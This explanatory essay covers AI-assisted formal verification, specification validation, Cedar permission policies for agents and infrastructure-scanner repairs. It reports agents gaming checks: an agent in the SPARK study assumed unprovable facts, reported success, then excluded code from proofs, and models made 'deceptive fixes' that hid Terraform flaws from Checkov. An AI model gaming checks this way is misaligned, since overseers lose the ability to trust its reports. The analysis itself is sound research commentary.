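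ETV Bharat and Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describe how people and agents divided the work. The researchers set the scope and wrote instructions for agents with different jobs, such as writing specifications, proving and coordinating. Agents first described in Lean what each Arm processor instruction does, how registers and memory work, and how Linux runs a program. Researchers and a mix of models then translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents based on Google's Gemini Carbon model wrote the proofs. Finally, agents audited the result and flagged the parts that a person should recheck.

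Tom's Hardware reports 1.2 million lines of Lean about the mathematical reasoning behind the protocol and another 5.3 million about the compiled program. Roughly, the smaller part shows that a program that follows the protocol's description has the security properties, and the larger part shows that the compiled program follows the description. The published totals differ. The summary of DeepMind's announcement gives over three million lines, while press reports on the announcement and the technical paper give over six million.

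People have to get the specifications and the description of the machine right, but these total only about 26,000 lines, or one for every 250 lines of proof, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. The agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for human review. If that means 1% of all the Lean code, people would still have to read some 65,000 lines carefully.

The project took four weeks. DeepMind had a head start from Signal's earlier verification work, according to a summary of Wired's reporting by Xataka, a Spanish technology site. DeepMind hasn't disclosed what the computing cost, so outsiders can't tell whether another organisation could afford to do the same. The researchers spent most of their own effort on the specifications. Tom's Hardware quotes their main lesson: "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

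The analysis found no new vulnerabilities, which could mean that the code is sound or that the specifications are too weak to expose its faults. To test the specifications, the researchers took a separate copy of the code and put back two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago. In both cases the system proved that the altered code was insecure. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a failure to prove security, which might only mean that the agents missed a proof that exists. Ma and colleagues use a weaker version of this check by requiring that the original buggy code fail verification. The test shows that the specifications rule out these two bugs, but two is a small sample and the researchers knew about both in advance, so it is unclear how many others the specifications would catch.

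The result also depends on several assumptions and has clear boundaries:

- The proofs treat the low-level cryptographic components as building blocks that behave as their contracts say. If one of those components has a bug, the proofs about the rest of the code would not reveal it.
- PQXDH itself protects the confidentiality of messages against future quantum computers, but the two parties' proof of identity still relies on a classical assumption, which such a computer might break.
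- The researchers verified libsignal as compiled for Linux on Arm processors, with a little additional code around it. A different build, for another system or with another compiler, has different instructions.
- The proofs don't cover the rest of the Signal app. Someone who added code to copy messages before encryption would not violate any of the properties.

Ganglani (2026) adds in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, a critical blog post about the announcement, that the researchers did not check for crashes or memory leaks. If so, a malformed message could crash the app without contradicting the proofs. By contrast, OSS-Verify's proofs cover only crashes. Signal's own proofs for its newer key-changing component also rule out panics, so the efforts partly complement each other.

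### The cost of writing proofs and keeping them

Verifying seL4 took about 23 lines of proof for every line of C. Agents' proofs are no shorter, and may be longer, but agents write them much faster. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports on a project by the computer scientist Ilya Sergey to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts on blockchains. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that rejects programs that might use the same data in conflicting ways. With Claude's help, Sergey produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days. The estimate for the same work without AI was five to six months. That would make the project four or five times faster, but nobody did the work without AI to check the estimate. Claude repaired broken proofs, repeated established patterns and handled routine cases. Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies,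 and the reasoning about calls between functions alone took two days.

Agents have also moved existing verified software to a different proof checker. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers spent years proving in Rocq that the compiled program behaves like the original. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that several coding agents working in parallel ported the compiler to Lean in six weeks. A port is easier than a new proof because the agents can follow an existing argument, but the result suggests that a company could switch proof checkers later.

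Code that has to run fast needs more proof. As Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* points out, the code that ships rarely looks like the clean algorithm in the standard, because developers have reshaped its loops, manipulated individual bits and used special processor instructions. A small example shows where the extra work comes from. Suppose a program has to divide a whole number x by 3 and round down. Division is slow on many processors, so a developer multiplies by 171 and divides by 512 instead, which the processor can do by shifting the bits nine places. Since 3 × 171 = 513, the new formula gives, before rounding:

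171x/512 = x/3 + x/1536

Before rounding, the fast version's result is too large by x/1536, and the proof has to show that rounding down removes this error. The fractional part of x/3 is at most 2/3, so rounding down works as long as x/1536 is less than 1/3, which means x must be below 512. At x = 512 the fast version gives 171, but the correct answer is 170. The faster line of code therefore needs a short proof and adds a precondition that every caller must meet. A cryptographic library contains many such shortcuts, and someone has to extend the proof each time a developer adds one.

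Proofs also need maintenance when the code stays the same. Many proofs contain commands such as "simplify this formula" and leave the details to the proof tool. If a new version of the tool simplifies the formula differently, the next step may fail. Similarly, a small change in an SMT solver's search strategy may turn a proof that took a second into one that never finishes. The program is as correct as before, but the gate will reject it. A team can avoid this by staying with the old version of the tool, but then it misses corrections to the tool. Some upgrades require more extensive changes to proofs. When Lean moved from version 3 to version 4, its users wrote a program called Mathport to help translate their existing proofs.

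Repairs of this kind are tedious but usually follow a pattern, and Sergey's experience suggests that agents are well suited to them. Agents may also be what keeps verification of compiled code practical. Each new release of libsignal will contain different machine instructions, even if the developers have only updated their compiler. The 1.2 million lines about the protocol could probably stay as they are, but some of the 5.3 million lines about the instructions would need new proofs. DeepMind's four weeks of work covered one version, and a company that releases software every week will care more about how much work the next version takes.

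### Ordinary business software

Cryptography is unusually well suited to writing software together with its proof. Public standards define what the algorithms must compute, the code interacts little with other systems, and a single mistake can expose millions of people, which justifies the effort. An online shop's refund program is less suited. Its rules may be spread across a contract, a few emails and what someone in accounting remembers. It also depends on a database, a payment provider and a tax table, and the shop may change its returns policy next month.

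Vero provides little evidence about how agents would handle this, because they receive all the specifications in advance. Each function has between three and four specifications on average, and someone at the shop would have to write or at least approve similar ones. The agents also write new code in Lean, while most companies have years of existing code in Python, Java or similar languages.

SWE-Proof is closer to everyday maintenance because it uses real bugs from real Python projects. But the fixes are small, changing an average of two functions and 14 lines. Ma and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set whose fixes average nine functions and 146 lines, but Claude's success rates were measured on the smaller fixes. The libraries in these benchmarks also have good documentation and test suites to help an agent work out what the code should do, while many internal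 business programs have neither.

Even so, the results are good enough to make proofs worth trying for parts of a business system. A function that splits payments, a check on who may approve a refund or a program that reads uploaded files can have a specification short enough for a person to review. If the agent fails to find a proof, the gate keeps the old version and the company loses some time. The code around the verified part would still go through tests and human review, and it would have to meet the verified part's preconditions. In the refund program, that code might check at run time that an amount from the payment provider is not negative before passing it on, because a proof about the shop's own code cannot establish what another company's server will send.

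## How can anyone tell that the specification says what was meant?

Even if an agent proves that part of a refund program meets its specification, someone still has to check that the specification describes the right behavior. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm called this second check validation, to distinguish it from verification, which checks that the software meets its specification.

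A proof shows only that code meets its specification, which may not say what was meant. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used 182 short programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. All 182 passed verification, although their contracts (the specifications written in the code) did not match the English descriptions beside them.

### Wrong, incomplete and vacuous specifications

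A *wrong* specification requires something other than what was meant. In one of the 182 cases, the function should remove the first element of a list, according to its description, but the contract specifies removing the last, so for the list 10, 20, 30 it requires 10, 20 instead of 20, 30.

An *incomplete* specification leaves out part of what was meant. If the specification for splitting a payment lacked the condition on the sum, a program could pay everyone nothing and pass, because the shares would still be equal. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example of a specification, written by a language model, for a function that should turn small letters into capitals and vice versa. The specification covers only small letters and requires only that each become some capital letter, so a program that turned every "b" into "Q" would pass.

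A *vacuous* specification has preconditions that nothing meets. If the splitting function required both n ≥ 1 and n < 1, its guarantee would apply to no call, so any program would satisfy the specification. As with any bad precondition, this mistake would be found only if the callers were verified too. Rules about events can also be vacuous. *LASA* (2025) gives the rule that every request is eventually followed by a grant, which holds in any system where nobody sends a request.

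A specification that is too strict usually gets noticed because a correct program fails to meet it, but one that is too weak causes no error message. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures of a small model trained to write Dafny and found that 60 had specifications that were too weak, and the programs often verified anyway. Only four had trivial specifications of the sort a cheating model might write, so most of the weak ones look like ordinary mistakes.

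### The Ada/SPARK study

*The Prover Is the Judge* describes in detail what can get past a prover. In this July 2026 study, Tobias Philipp of the German company secunet had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for formal analysis. The agents produced encryption algorithms, several protocols for secure connections and a chat client that runs without an ordinary operating system. The collection, including one hand-written module, has 77,700 lines of code. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, proved all 49,280 proof obligations. The human supervisor gave strategic hints and reviewed results, but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs.

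Most of these proofs establish little about what the software computes. The hash functions, the AES cipher, one key-exchange algorithm, some parsing code and the hand-written module have proofs of functional correctness. For the post-quantum algorithms and the protocols, the proofs show little more than the absence of run-time errors.

Philipp estimates that supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less time than comparable verification by hand. For the one algorithm compared, FrodoKEM, supervision took about six hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a similar implementation and proof. That gives a factor of 40, which Philipp lowers to 20 to allow for review and for preparing the agent's instructions. One junior developer and one algorithm can't support a general figure, and Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only. It also covers only run-time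 errors, so it doesn't show how long a proof of functional correctness would have taken.

Two bugs remained after the proofs succeeded. One was in the agent's encoder. FrodoKEM has several sizes, called parameter sets, and the encoder always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the smallest set but wrong for the larger ones. The proof obligations all held because packing the wrong number of bits doesn't cause a crash. The code also passed the official test vectors, which are published inputs with their correct outputs, for the smallest set, and only the vectors for the larger sets exposed the bug. Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the specification seems incomplete rather than wrong, since no proof about FrodoKEM covered what the encoder should output.

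The other bug was the transposition in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Both ends derive their encryption keys by hashing four values in a fixed order. K is a shared secret, H is a hash of the opening exchange, and X is a letter that indicates which key to derive. The standard requires:

K, H, X, session identifier

The agent used:

K, X, H, session identifier

When Philipp's software connected to OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, the opening handshake succeeded because it doesn't use the derived keys, but the first encrypted message failed. If the agent had tested its client only against its own server, both would have derived the same wrong keys, and the bug could have gone unnoticed.

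Test vectors and OpenSSH could catch these bugs because other people had created both from the same standards. A shop's refund rules have no official test vectors and no other implementation.

The number of discharged obligations can also mislead, because an agent can reduce what it has to prove. While working on another algorithm, the agent told GNATprove to assume facts it could not prove, then reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, the agent excluded code from verification in many places. Some code, such as network handling, has to stay outside the proofs, so Philipp could not ban exclusions altogether, and people still have to review them.

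### Verus-SpecBench

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents get a specification right, which Philipp's study doesn't show. Its benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, contains 581 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The agent reads the English description of a problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition in Verus. It does not have to write the program or a proof.

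The benchmark tests each specification in four ways. Suppose the task is to find the first position of a number k in a sorted list, counting from 0, or to return −1 if k is missing. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, a faithful specification must:

- accept the list as a valid input (a precondition that required each number to be larger than the last would fail here);
- reject an unsorted list such as 3, 2, 3;
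- accept the answer −1 for k = 24;
- reject the answer 3 for k = 20, because the first 20 is at position 1.

Verus specifications are logical formulas that a computer can't normally run, so the researchers extended a tool that compiles them into ordinary Rust code. They got wrong answers from Codeforces, where contestants try to break each other's programs with awkward inputs, called hacks. When a hack succeeds, the faulty program's output becomes a wrong answer that the specification must reject. Each problem has more than 200 tests on average, and a specification must pass all of them.

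| Model | Accepts all the right behaviour | Also rejects all the wrong behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. The last three, whose weights are public, lost many points to syntax errors, whereas nearly a quarter of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications that accepted all correct behaviour also accepted some incorrect behaviour.

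In one such case, the task was to pair up numbers that have no common divisor except 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepts 3 and 6. Another task gives a list of sticks and asks for four that form a rectangle with the smallest possible value of P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. From sticks of length 2, 8, 1, 4, 8, 2, 1 and 5, the best choice is a 1-by-2 rectangle, with 6²/2 = 18. The model's specification required a rectangle but not the smallest P²/S, so a program could return 1 by 8, with 18²/8 = 40.5, and still have a valid proof.

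Other specifications were too strict. Gemini's postcondition for one geometry problem was so complicated that it rejected correct answers, while Claude solved the same problem with a simpler description.

The models could often solve the problems they failed to specify. Among the problems where GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a bad specification, the researchers could test 187 as ordinary programming tasks, and it solved 153 of them in Python. Its specifications also varied between attempts. Each of three runs specified 56% to 58% of the problems correctly, but only 35% of the problems were specified correctly in all three.

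Error rates could be higher for ordinary business software, because Codeforces descriptions spell out the permitted inputs and the required output, and each task fits in a single file.

### Known answers and planted bugs

A team can test its own specifications in the same way, even before anyone has written the program. For 100 cents and three payees, the payment specification should accept the shares 34, 33, 33 and reject both 33, 33, 33 and 0, 0, 0. If it accepts either of the last two, it is missing a condition on the sum.

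Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes an automated way to test a specification. The method takes tests with known answers, alters the answers, and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but the automated test showed that an empty result always satisfies it. It also needed to require that the result include every element found in both lists.

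The altered answers have to be plausible mistakes, or even a weak specification will reject them. *SpecRL* (2026) has a language model propose them, such as results that are off by one. Some altered answers may also be correct. For example, the shares 33, 34, 33 differ from 34, 33, 33 but split the payment just as well.

When a program already exists, researchers can plant bugs in it instead. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) makes a small change to a reference program, such as turning a plus into a minus, and looks for an input x where the original f and the altered version f′ give different outputs. f′(x) is then a wrong output for x, which the specification should reject.

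*Spec-Harness* tried 33 altered versions of the letter-swapping function. Verification failed for 36% of them under the flawed specification, 94% under an exact one, and 9% under an empty one. The failures under the empty specification occurred only because the verifier could not prove a range check in some altered code. These rates rank the specifications correctly but don't show which condition is missing.

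Testing a specification with planted bugs also measures only how closely it fits the program. If the specification for FrodoKEM had required the encoder always to pack two bits, it would have matched the agent's faulty code, rejected any change to it, and received an excellent score. The two old Signal bugs that DeepMind put back were a better test in this respect, because people had already recognised them as bugs.

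Someone has to say which results are correct, but software can choose which cases to show them. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs from a request and finds inputs for which they produce different results. It then shows the user a possible result, and the user says whether it is right. In a small study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it.

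### A second specification

Another remedy is to have two agents formalise the same request separately and compare the results. *The Prover Is the Judge* suggests that cheap agents could make this old idea from safety engineering affordable.

In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had one model turn the eligibility rules of 96 clinical trials into a specification and another write a program from the same rules, which include numerical limits on things like age. Dafny then checked whether the program met the specification. In an early version, both models started from the same list of extracted facts, so they had no chance to disagree, and 50 of 52 documents passed at the first attempt. When each had to work from the original text, the same model in both roles agreed with itself on only 59.3% of the documents. The strongest pair of models agreed on 34.4% and extracted contradictory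 limits from 42.7%.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Maji told one model to follow the wording literally and the other to infer the clinical intent, which built some disagreement into the experiment. The same-model test also used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model.

Disagreement still shows a person which passages need a closer look. Agreement is weaker evidence, since two models may misread a sentence in the same way. It can also be fake, as when one program in Maji's experiment passed by calling the specification it was supposed to match.

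### Translating back into English

Many people who know what they want can't read a formal specification. Amster and colleagues therefore have one model translate the specification back into English and a second model compare the translation with the original request. The first model must not see the request, because a model told that the function should sort a list tends to read sorting into the specification. When the researchers showed it the request, the share of defective specifications that the method caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points.

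The method's score is the average of the share of good specifications it accepts and the share of bad ones it flags. Across four formal languages, it scored 88% to 93%, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model given both texts. With more guidance, the single model scored 83% to 89%.

Back-translation improved on the guided model mostly by raising fewer false alarms. For specifications in Lean, it caught only 88.4% of the bad ones, while the guided model caught 95.9%. A false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, but a missed fault goes into production with a valid proof, so a deployment gate might do better with the guided model despite its lower average score.

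Some faults cannot be found by comparing texts. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a theorem about the infinitely many points in a region where a certain function equals zero. The source lists these points by distance from the origin, but an agent's Lean version required a list in which one coordinate keeps increasing. No such list can contain all the points, because some of them have values of that coordinate arbitrarily close to zero. Similarly, nobody can list 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on in increasing order, because there is no smallest number to put first. The Lean version's assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The back-translation looked faithful, and every language model that judged the theorem accepted it.

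A mechanical check found the fault by replacing the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and running the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and contradictory assumptions are the likely reason. Program contracts allow a simpler test, because a single input that meets all the preconditions shows that they are not contradictory. For the splitting function, 100 cents and three payees is such an input. According to *KaPilot* (2026), Kani, a verifier for Rust, automatically detects contracts with contradictory preconditions by checking whether any execution can reach each part of the contract.

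Mei and Douglas combined language-model judges with this check and with numerical tests. On three sets of mathematical statements, 4.8%, 1.9% and 9.2% of the statements that passed were wrong, compared with 15.7%, 4.4% and 14.8% when GPT-5.5 judged alone. The combined procedure also flagged 15% to 45% of the correct statements, which creates a lot of work for reviewers.

### Reading the trusted part

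In the end a person has to read the specification and the definitions it uses. Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that Claude formalised the main theorems from about 30 pages of new cryptographic arguments at Succinct, a company that develops cryptographic software. Claude wrote the proofs largely on its own, but people revised the theorem statements and definitions over dozens of rounds. For a full protocol, these statements and definitions can run to a thousand lines of Lean.

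Many errors were easy to overlook. Claude repeatedly swapped "for every" and "there exists", which can turn "every customer has a password" into "there is one password that every customer has". It also defined attackers who knew less than real ones would, which makes a system look more secure than it is. The team found most of the problems only after building a page that showed the Lean code next to the English statements. Dalal recommends that people write the specification by hand and leave only the proofs to the model.

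Careful readers miss mistakes too. The experts who called the common-elements specification "strong" overlooked the case of an empty list, and people who reviewed Vero manually missed errors that agents' proofs later exposed. Reviewers will probably do better if they also see examples of what the specification accepts and rejects.

### Is the risk manageable?

Kleppmann expected the difficulty to move from the proof to the specification. He suggested that AI agents could help by translating between formal and natural language. He wrote that some subtleties might get lost, but "this seems like a manageable risk".

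Whether he is right depends on who checks the translation. It isn't enough for one agent to write the specification and a language model to approve it. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, even the best model got 22% of the specifications wrong, and GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of 191 faulty specifications it had written itself. Combining several checks brings the risk down considerably, as Mei and Douglas show. But if 5% of accepted specifications were still wrong, a company that approved 200 a year would put ten bad ones into use. (Their figures come from mathematical statements, and the rate for business software could be higher or lower.)

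A weak specification does limited harm if developers still review and test the code. Kleppmann hopes that people will eventually stop looking at AI-generated code, much as they ignore the machine code from a compiler. The specification would then be one of the few places where anyone could notice a misunderstanding. Kleppmann is probably right that writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof by hand, but once agents write the proofs, most of the remaining work is in the specification, as Succinct found.

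### Why no proof can close the gap

A proof relates formal statements to each other, and what the payments manager wants is not a formal statement. Suppose someone writes a second, more careful specification of what the manager wants, and an agent proves that it is equivalent to the first. Someone still has to ask whether the second specification says what the manager meant, and the same would be true of a third.

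Such a proof can still be valuable if the second specification is easier to read. But the intent itself may be unclear. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, without any number that occurred twice. Only the person who made the request can say which is right, and that person may not have thought about it.

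The request may also contain a mistake, which a faithful translation preserves. In one statement that Mei and Douglas checked, a single constant C was supposed to limit the error of a certain approximation, however many terms one uses. For the function e^z and two terms, this means that |z| ≤ C|z|² for every z up to size 1. For any z other than zero, C would have to be at least 1/|z|, which grows without limit as z approaches zero, so no constant works. The language-model judges correctly found the Lean version faithful to the text, but a numerical test found that the text was false.

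Proofs can, however, show people what a specification leaves open. In the payment example, let m be the smallest share. Since no two shares differ by more than 1, every payee gets either m or m + 1 cents. If k payees get the extra cent, then k is less than n, and the total is:

nm + k = A

So m must be A/n rounded down, and k must be the remainder. The specification therefore fixes every amount and leaves open only who gets the extra cents. The manager accepted this when approving the specification, but may not have realised that the program could choose the same people every month for years.

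## Which safety and permission rules can be checked automatically?

The specification for splitting a payment describes what one function has to compute. Companies also want rules about what an agent may do, such as which refunds it may pay, whose records it may read and which servers it may change. How hard such a rule is to check depends mostly on how much information a checker needs to detect a breach. Some rules can be checked by looking at a single action. Others depend on the history of a run, and secrecy rules require comparing one run with another.

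### Single actions, histories and pairs of runs

"Every refund must be under $200" is a condition on a single action, so a checker needs only the request.

Whether a refund breaks the rule "The agent may refund at most $1,000 a day" depends on the refunds already made that day, so checking the rule during a run requires keeping a running total. To prove the rule in advance, a verifier needs an invariant, such as that the total refunded so far today never exceeds $1,000.

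"Customers must learn nothing about the shop's bank balance" is an information-flow rule. Its standard formal version is *noninterference*, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. Divide a program's inputs into public ones, p, and secret ones, s, and let output(p, s) be everything an outsider can see. The program satisfies noninterference if, for every p and every two secrets s and s′:

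output(p, s) = output(p, s′)

Suppose an agent tells customers whether the shop can pay a refund today, and its program answers yes if the requested amount is no larger than the shop's secret bank balance. For a request of $500, the answer is no if the balance is $400 and yes if it is $600. You have to compare the two answers to see that they depend on the secret. If the balance is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,023, a customer can find it with ten questions, because each well-chosen question halves the remaining possibilities.

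A verification tool can check noninterference by comparing two copies of the program. It gives both the same public input but different secrets, then uses a solver to search for a case where the outputs differ. Most useful programs fail this test in some way. A login page, for example, fails because the message "wrong password" reveals something about the right one. Someone therefore has to decide which leaks are acceptable and write them into the specification as exceptions.

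### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out the limits of a monitor that watches a program run and stops it before a forbidden step. Firewalls and operating system access checks work this way. The monitor's decisions can depend on every step so far, but not on what the program will do next or would have done with other inputs.

A monitor can enforce a rule exactly only if the rule meets three conditions. First, the monitor must be able to check each run on its own. Second, if a partial run already breaks the rule, no later step can repair the breach, because the program might stop before reaching that step. Third, every breach must show up after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never act on it. Rules that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, so no monitor can exactly enforce any other kind of rule.

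Limits on single actions pass this test, and so do many rules that depend on a program's earlier actions, including what Basin (2012) calls history-based access control. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It switches to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on it blocks every message.

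The rule that every customer who pays must receive the service is not a safety property. It is broken between payment and delivery, but delivery would repair it. A monitor could enforce only a stricter rule, such as delivery before payment. Likewise, "nobody waits forever" is not a safety property, but "nobody waits more than 60 seconds" is. A monitor may still be unable to enforce the 60-second limit, because it can detect that the limit is approaching but can't stop time from passing.

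A monitor that checks one run at a time can't enforce noninterference, because noninterference concerns pairs of runs. Stopping some runs can even create a leak. Suppose a program prints a random digit unrelated to the user's PIN. If a monitor stops every run in which the digit differs from the last digit of the PIN, anyone who sees a printed digit learns the PIN's last digit. Monitors can still help with secrecy by enforcing a stricter safety property, such as the ban on sending messages after reading a file, but that ban also blocks messages that contain nothing from the file.

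Schneider's result doesn't limit theorem provers, because they analyze the program itself and can cover all its runs. A gate that requires proofs can therefore enforce noninterference for a program before release. But no one can currently prove much about an AI agent that chooses its next step with a language model, and companies mostly rely on monitors for the agent's own actions.

### Cedar policies in Amazon's AgentCore

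Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a monitor as part of AgentCore, its service for running AI agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a gateway intercepts the agent's tool calls and checks each one against the customer's policies. Customers write these policies in Cedar, an open-source language for permission rules. A Cedar request contains a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context (other facts, such as the time or the amount).

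A shop might have two policies, here in plain English:

- Permit a refund if the amount is under $200.
- Forbid a refund if the order is more than 90 days old.

Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" policy matches it and no "forbid" policy does. It therefore denies any request that no policy covers, and adding a working "forbid" policy can never allow something new. The order of the policies makes no difference.

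Cedar has no general loops, and its policies can't change data or remember earlier requests. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that they designed the language so that a tool can translate every valid policy into a formula for an SMT solver. Rice's theorem doesn't apply because Cedar can't express arbitrary programs. Its grammar also lets a policy multiply an unknown number only by a fixed one, which avoids products of two unknowns, like n × q in the payment-splitting proof.

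The translation is sound, so if the solver finds no difference between two sets of policies, there is none. It is also complete, so every difference the solver finds is real. Finally, it is decidable, so the solver can in principle always reach an answer. On Cutler and colleagues' example policies, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

### Does the new policy allow more?

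AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example of a change that is easy to misread. A policy permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 units, except for limited-edition products. An edit then limits the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. This loosens the policy, since limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 units now qualify for the discount, but it may look like a tightening because it adds a condition.

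Let q be the number of units and L mean "the order includes limited-edition products". The two versions permit a discount when:

old: q ≥ 50 and not L

new: q ≥ 50 and not (L and q > 200)

To check whether the new version allows anything the old one denied, the tool uses the solver to search for a request that satisfies the new formula but not the old one. Any such request has q ≥ 50, so it can fail the old formula only if L is true. If L is true, the new formula requires q ≤ 200. The solutions are therefore limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 units, such as AWS's example of 73.

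The tool then checks for the reverse case, a request that satisfies the old formula but not the new one. L would have to be false for the request to satisfy the old formula and true for it to fail the new one. No such request can exist, so the new version is strictly more permissive.

The reverse comparison catches accidental restrictions. When Cutler and colleagues rewrote the rules for a to-do-list application, the solver found that interns could no longer see which lists they owned.

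*AutoCedar* (2026) uses the same comparison to check policies written by a language model. Many requirements can be written as Cedar policies, so people can set an upper limit on what is permitted before the model starts. The solver then checks that the model's policy permits nothing beyond that limit, much as a gate checks code against a frozen specification.

These comparisons take the policies as written, but a "forbid" policy may fail to apply when it should. If a refund request has no order date, for example, the 90-day policy causes an error. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores policies that cause errors, so the refund goes through if a "permit" policy matches.

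Cedar's validator can require the author to check that a date exists before using it. But "forbid the refund if there is a date and it is more than 90 days ago" still lets an undated order through, so the author also has to forbid refunds without a date. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which uses a different rule language, describes a related fault. A rule that relies on a wrong assumption about the data, such as the name of a job role, may never match and never cause an error. In a "permit" policy this fault causes an annoying refusal, but in a "forbid" policy it removes the protection.

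### Ten refunds of $199

A limit on each refund doesn't limit the total. If a policy allows refunds under $200, an agent can request ten refunds of $199 and take $1,990 from the account. Cedar approves all ten because it gives identical requests identical answers.

To limit the total, another part of the system has to record it. Let T be the amount already refunded today and a the amount of the new request. The shop's software can put T into the context, and the policy can permit a refund only if:

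a < 200 and T + a ≤ 1,000

The first five refunds bring the total to $995. A sixth would bring it to $1,194, so Cedar denies it. The proof for a whole day uses the invariant that the total, T, is at most $1,000. T starts at zero and every permitted refund leaves it at or below $1,000, so the limit holds however many requests the agent makes.

The proof depends on two things that Cedar can't ensure. The software has to add each refund to T before the next decision, which is harder when several agents work at once. T also has to come from the payment ledger rather than the agent, which could report zero every time. In AWS's discount example, the customer's status comes from a signed login token that the model can't alter, but the order quantity comes from the model's own tool call.

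### How much of this comes from Amazon?

Most of Cedar's designers worked at AWS, and they made the speed measurements themselves. But Cedar is open source, and its developers proved its central properties in Lean, so others can rerun the proofs. The proofs cover a model of Cedar, while the software that makes real decisions is a separate Rust program. The developers used extensive random testing to check that the two agree.

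The claims about AgentCore itself are harder to confirm. AWS calls the gateway, which sits outside the agent, "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent", but it checks only traffic that passes through it. If a developer gives the agent a direct connection to the payment system and a password for it, the agent can pay refunds without a policy check. AWS also writes that checking AI-written policies with a solver "significantly improves" their accuracy, but gives no figures.

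The nearest independent assessment covers a related product, Amazon Bedrock Agents, which controls access through Amazon's older permission system. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) rated the product's enforcement as substantial because every call passes through a permission check. They found nothing that narrows an agent's authority when it hands work to another agent, or that limits what an agent can learn by combining permitted queries. They based their ratings on Amazon's documentation, not on attempts to break the system.

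### Scanners for infrastructure configurations

Agents also edit the files that describe a company's servers, disks and networks. Terraform, a widely used tool, reads these files and creates the equipment in the cloud. Companies often check the files with a scanner such as Checkov, which looks for known mistakes.

*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a file that set up servers with unencrypted disks. After Checkov reported this, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed a setting so that the servers would no longer have public internet addresses. The edit was valid and looked like a security improvement, but the disks were still unencrypted. Chauhan's system ran Checkov again, got the same warning and passed it to the model, which added the missing line on its second attempt.

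IaC-Guard-V accepts a repair if Checkov can read the file, no longer reports the original problem and reports no new kind of problem. Chauhan tested three models with three ways of prompting on 50 Terraform files and 20 files for Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many servers, for a total of 630 runs. On the Terraform files, 32% to 50% of repairs passed when the model had one attempt, and 68% to 92% passed with feedback from Checkov and up to two retries. The two Claude models passed on all the Kubernetes files, even without feedback. The large improvement on Terraform files shows that models can learn to satisfy Checkov, which both provided the feedback and graded the repairs. A repair that satisfies Checkov does not always fix the problem.

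*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) looked for repairs that remove the scanner's warning but leave the flaw in place. In the main test, the targeted warning disappeared in 83.3% of 96 repairs. Only 10.4% of the repaired files had no warnings at all, but this figure isn't a fair measure of the model's repairs because it was told to leave unrelated parts alone.

The results were more troubling for the 14 repairs to real-world files that Terraform could process far enough for human reviewers to compare the planned result with the original. Ten of them passed the targeted check and Terraform's own checks but left the flaw in place. In nine of the ten, the flaw was a permission that applied to every resource, and the model had moved the wildcard "\*", which stands for "everything", to a place that Checkov did not check. Alsaid and colleagues call these "deceptive fixes", though the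 term describes the result and not the model's intentions.

The rate of ten in 14 probably doesn't apply to Terraform repairs in general, because the sample is small and the models were already old in 2026. When the researchers added supporting files so that Terraform could process more of the real-world cases, they found no deceptive fixes among 31 repairs.
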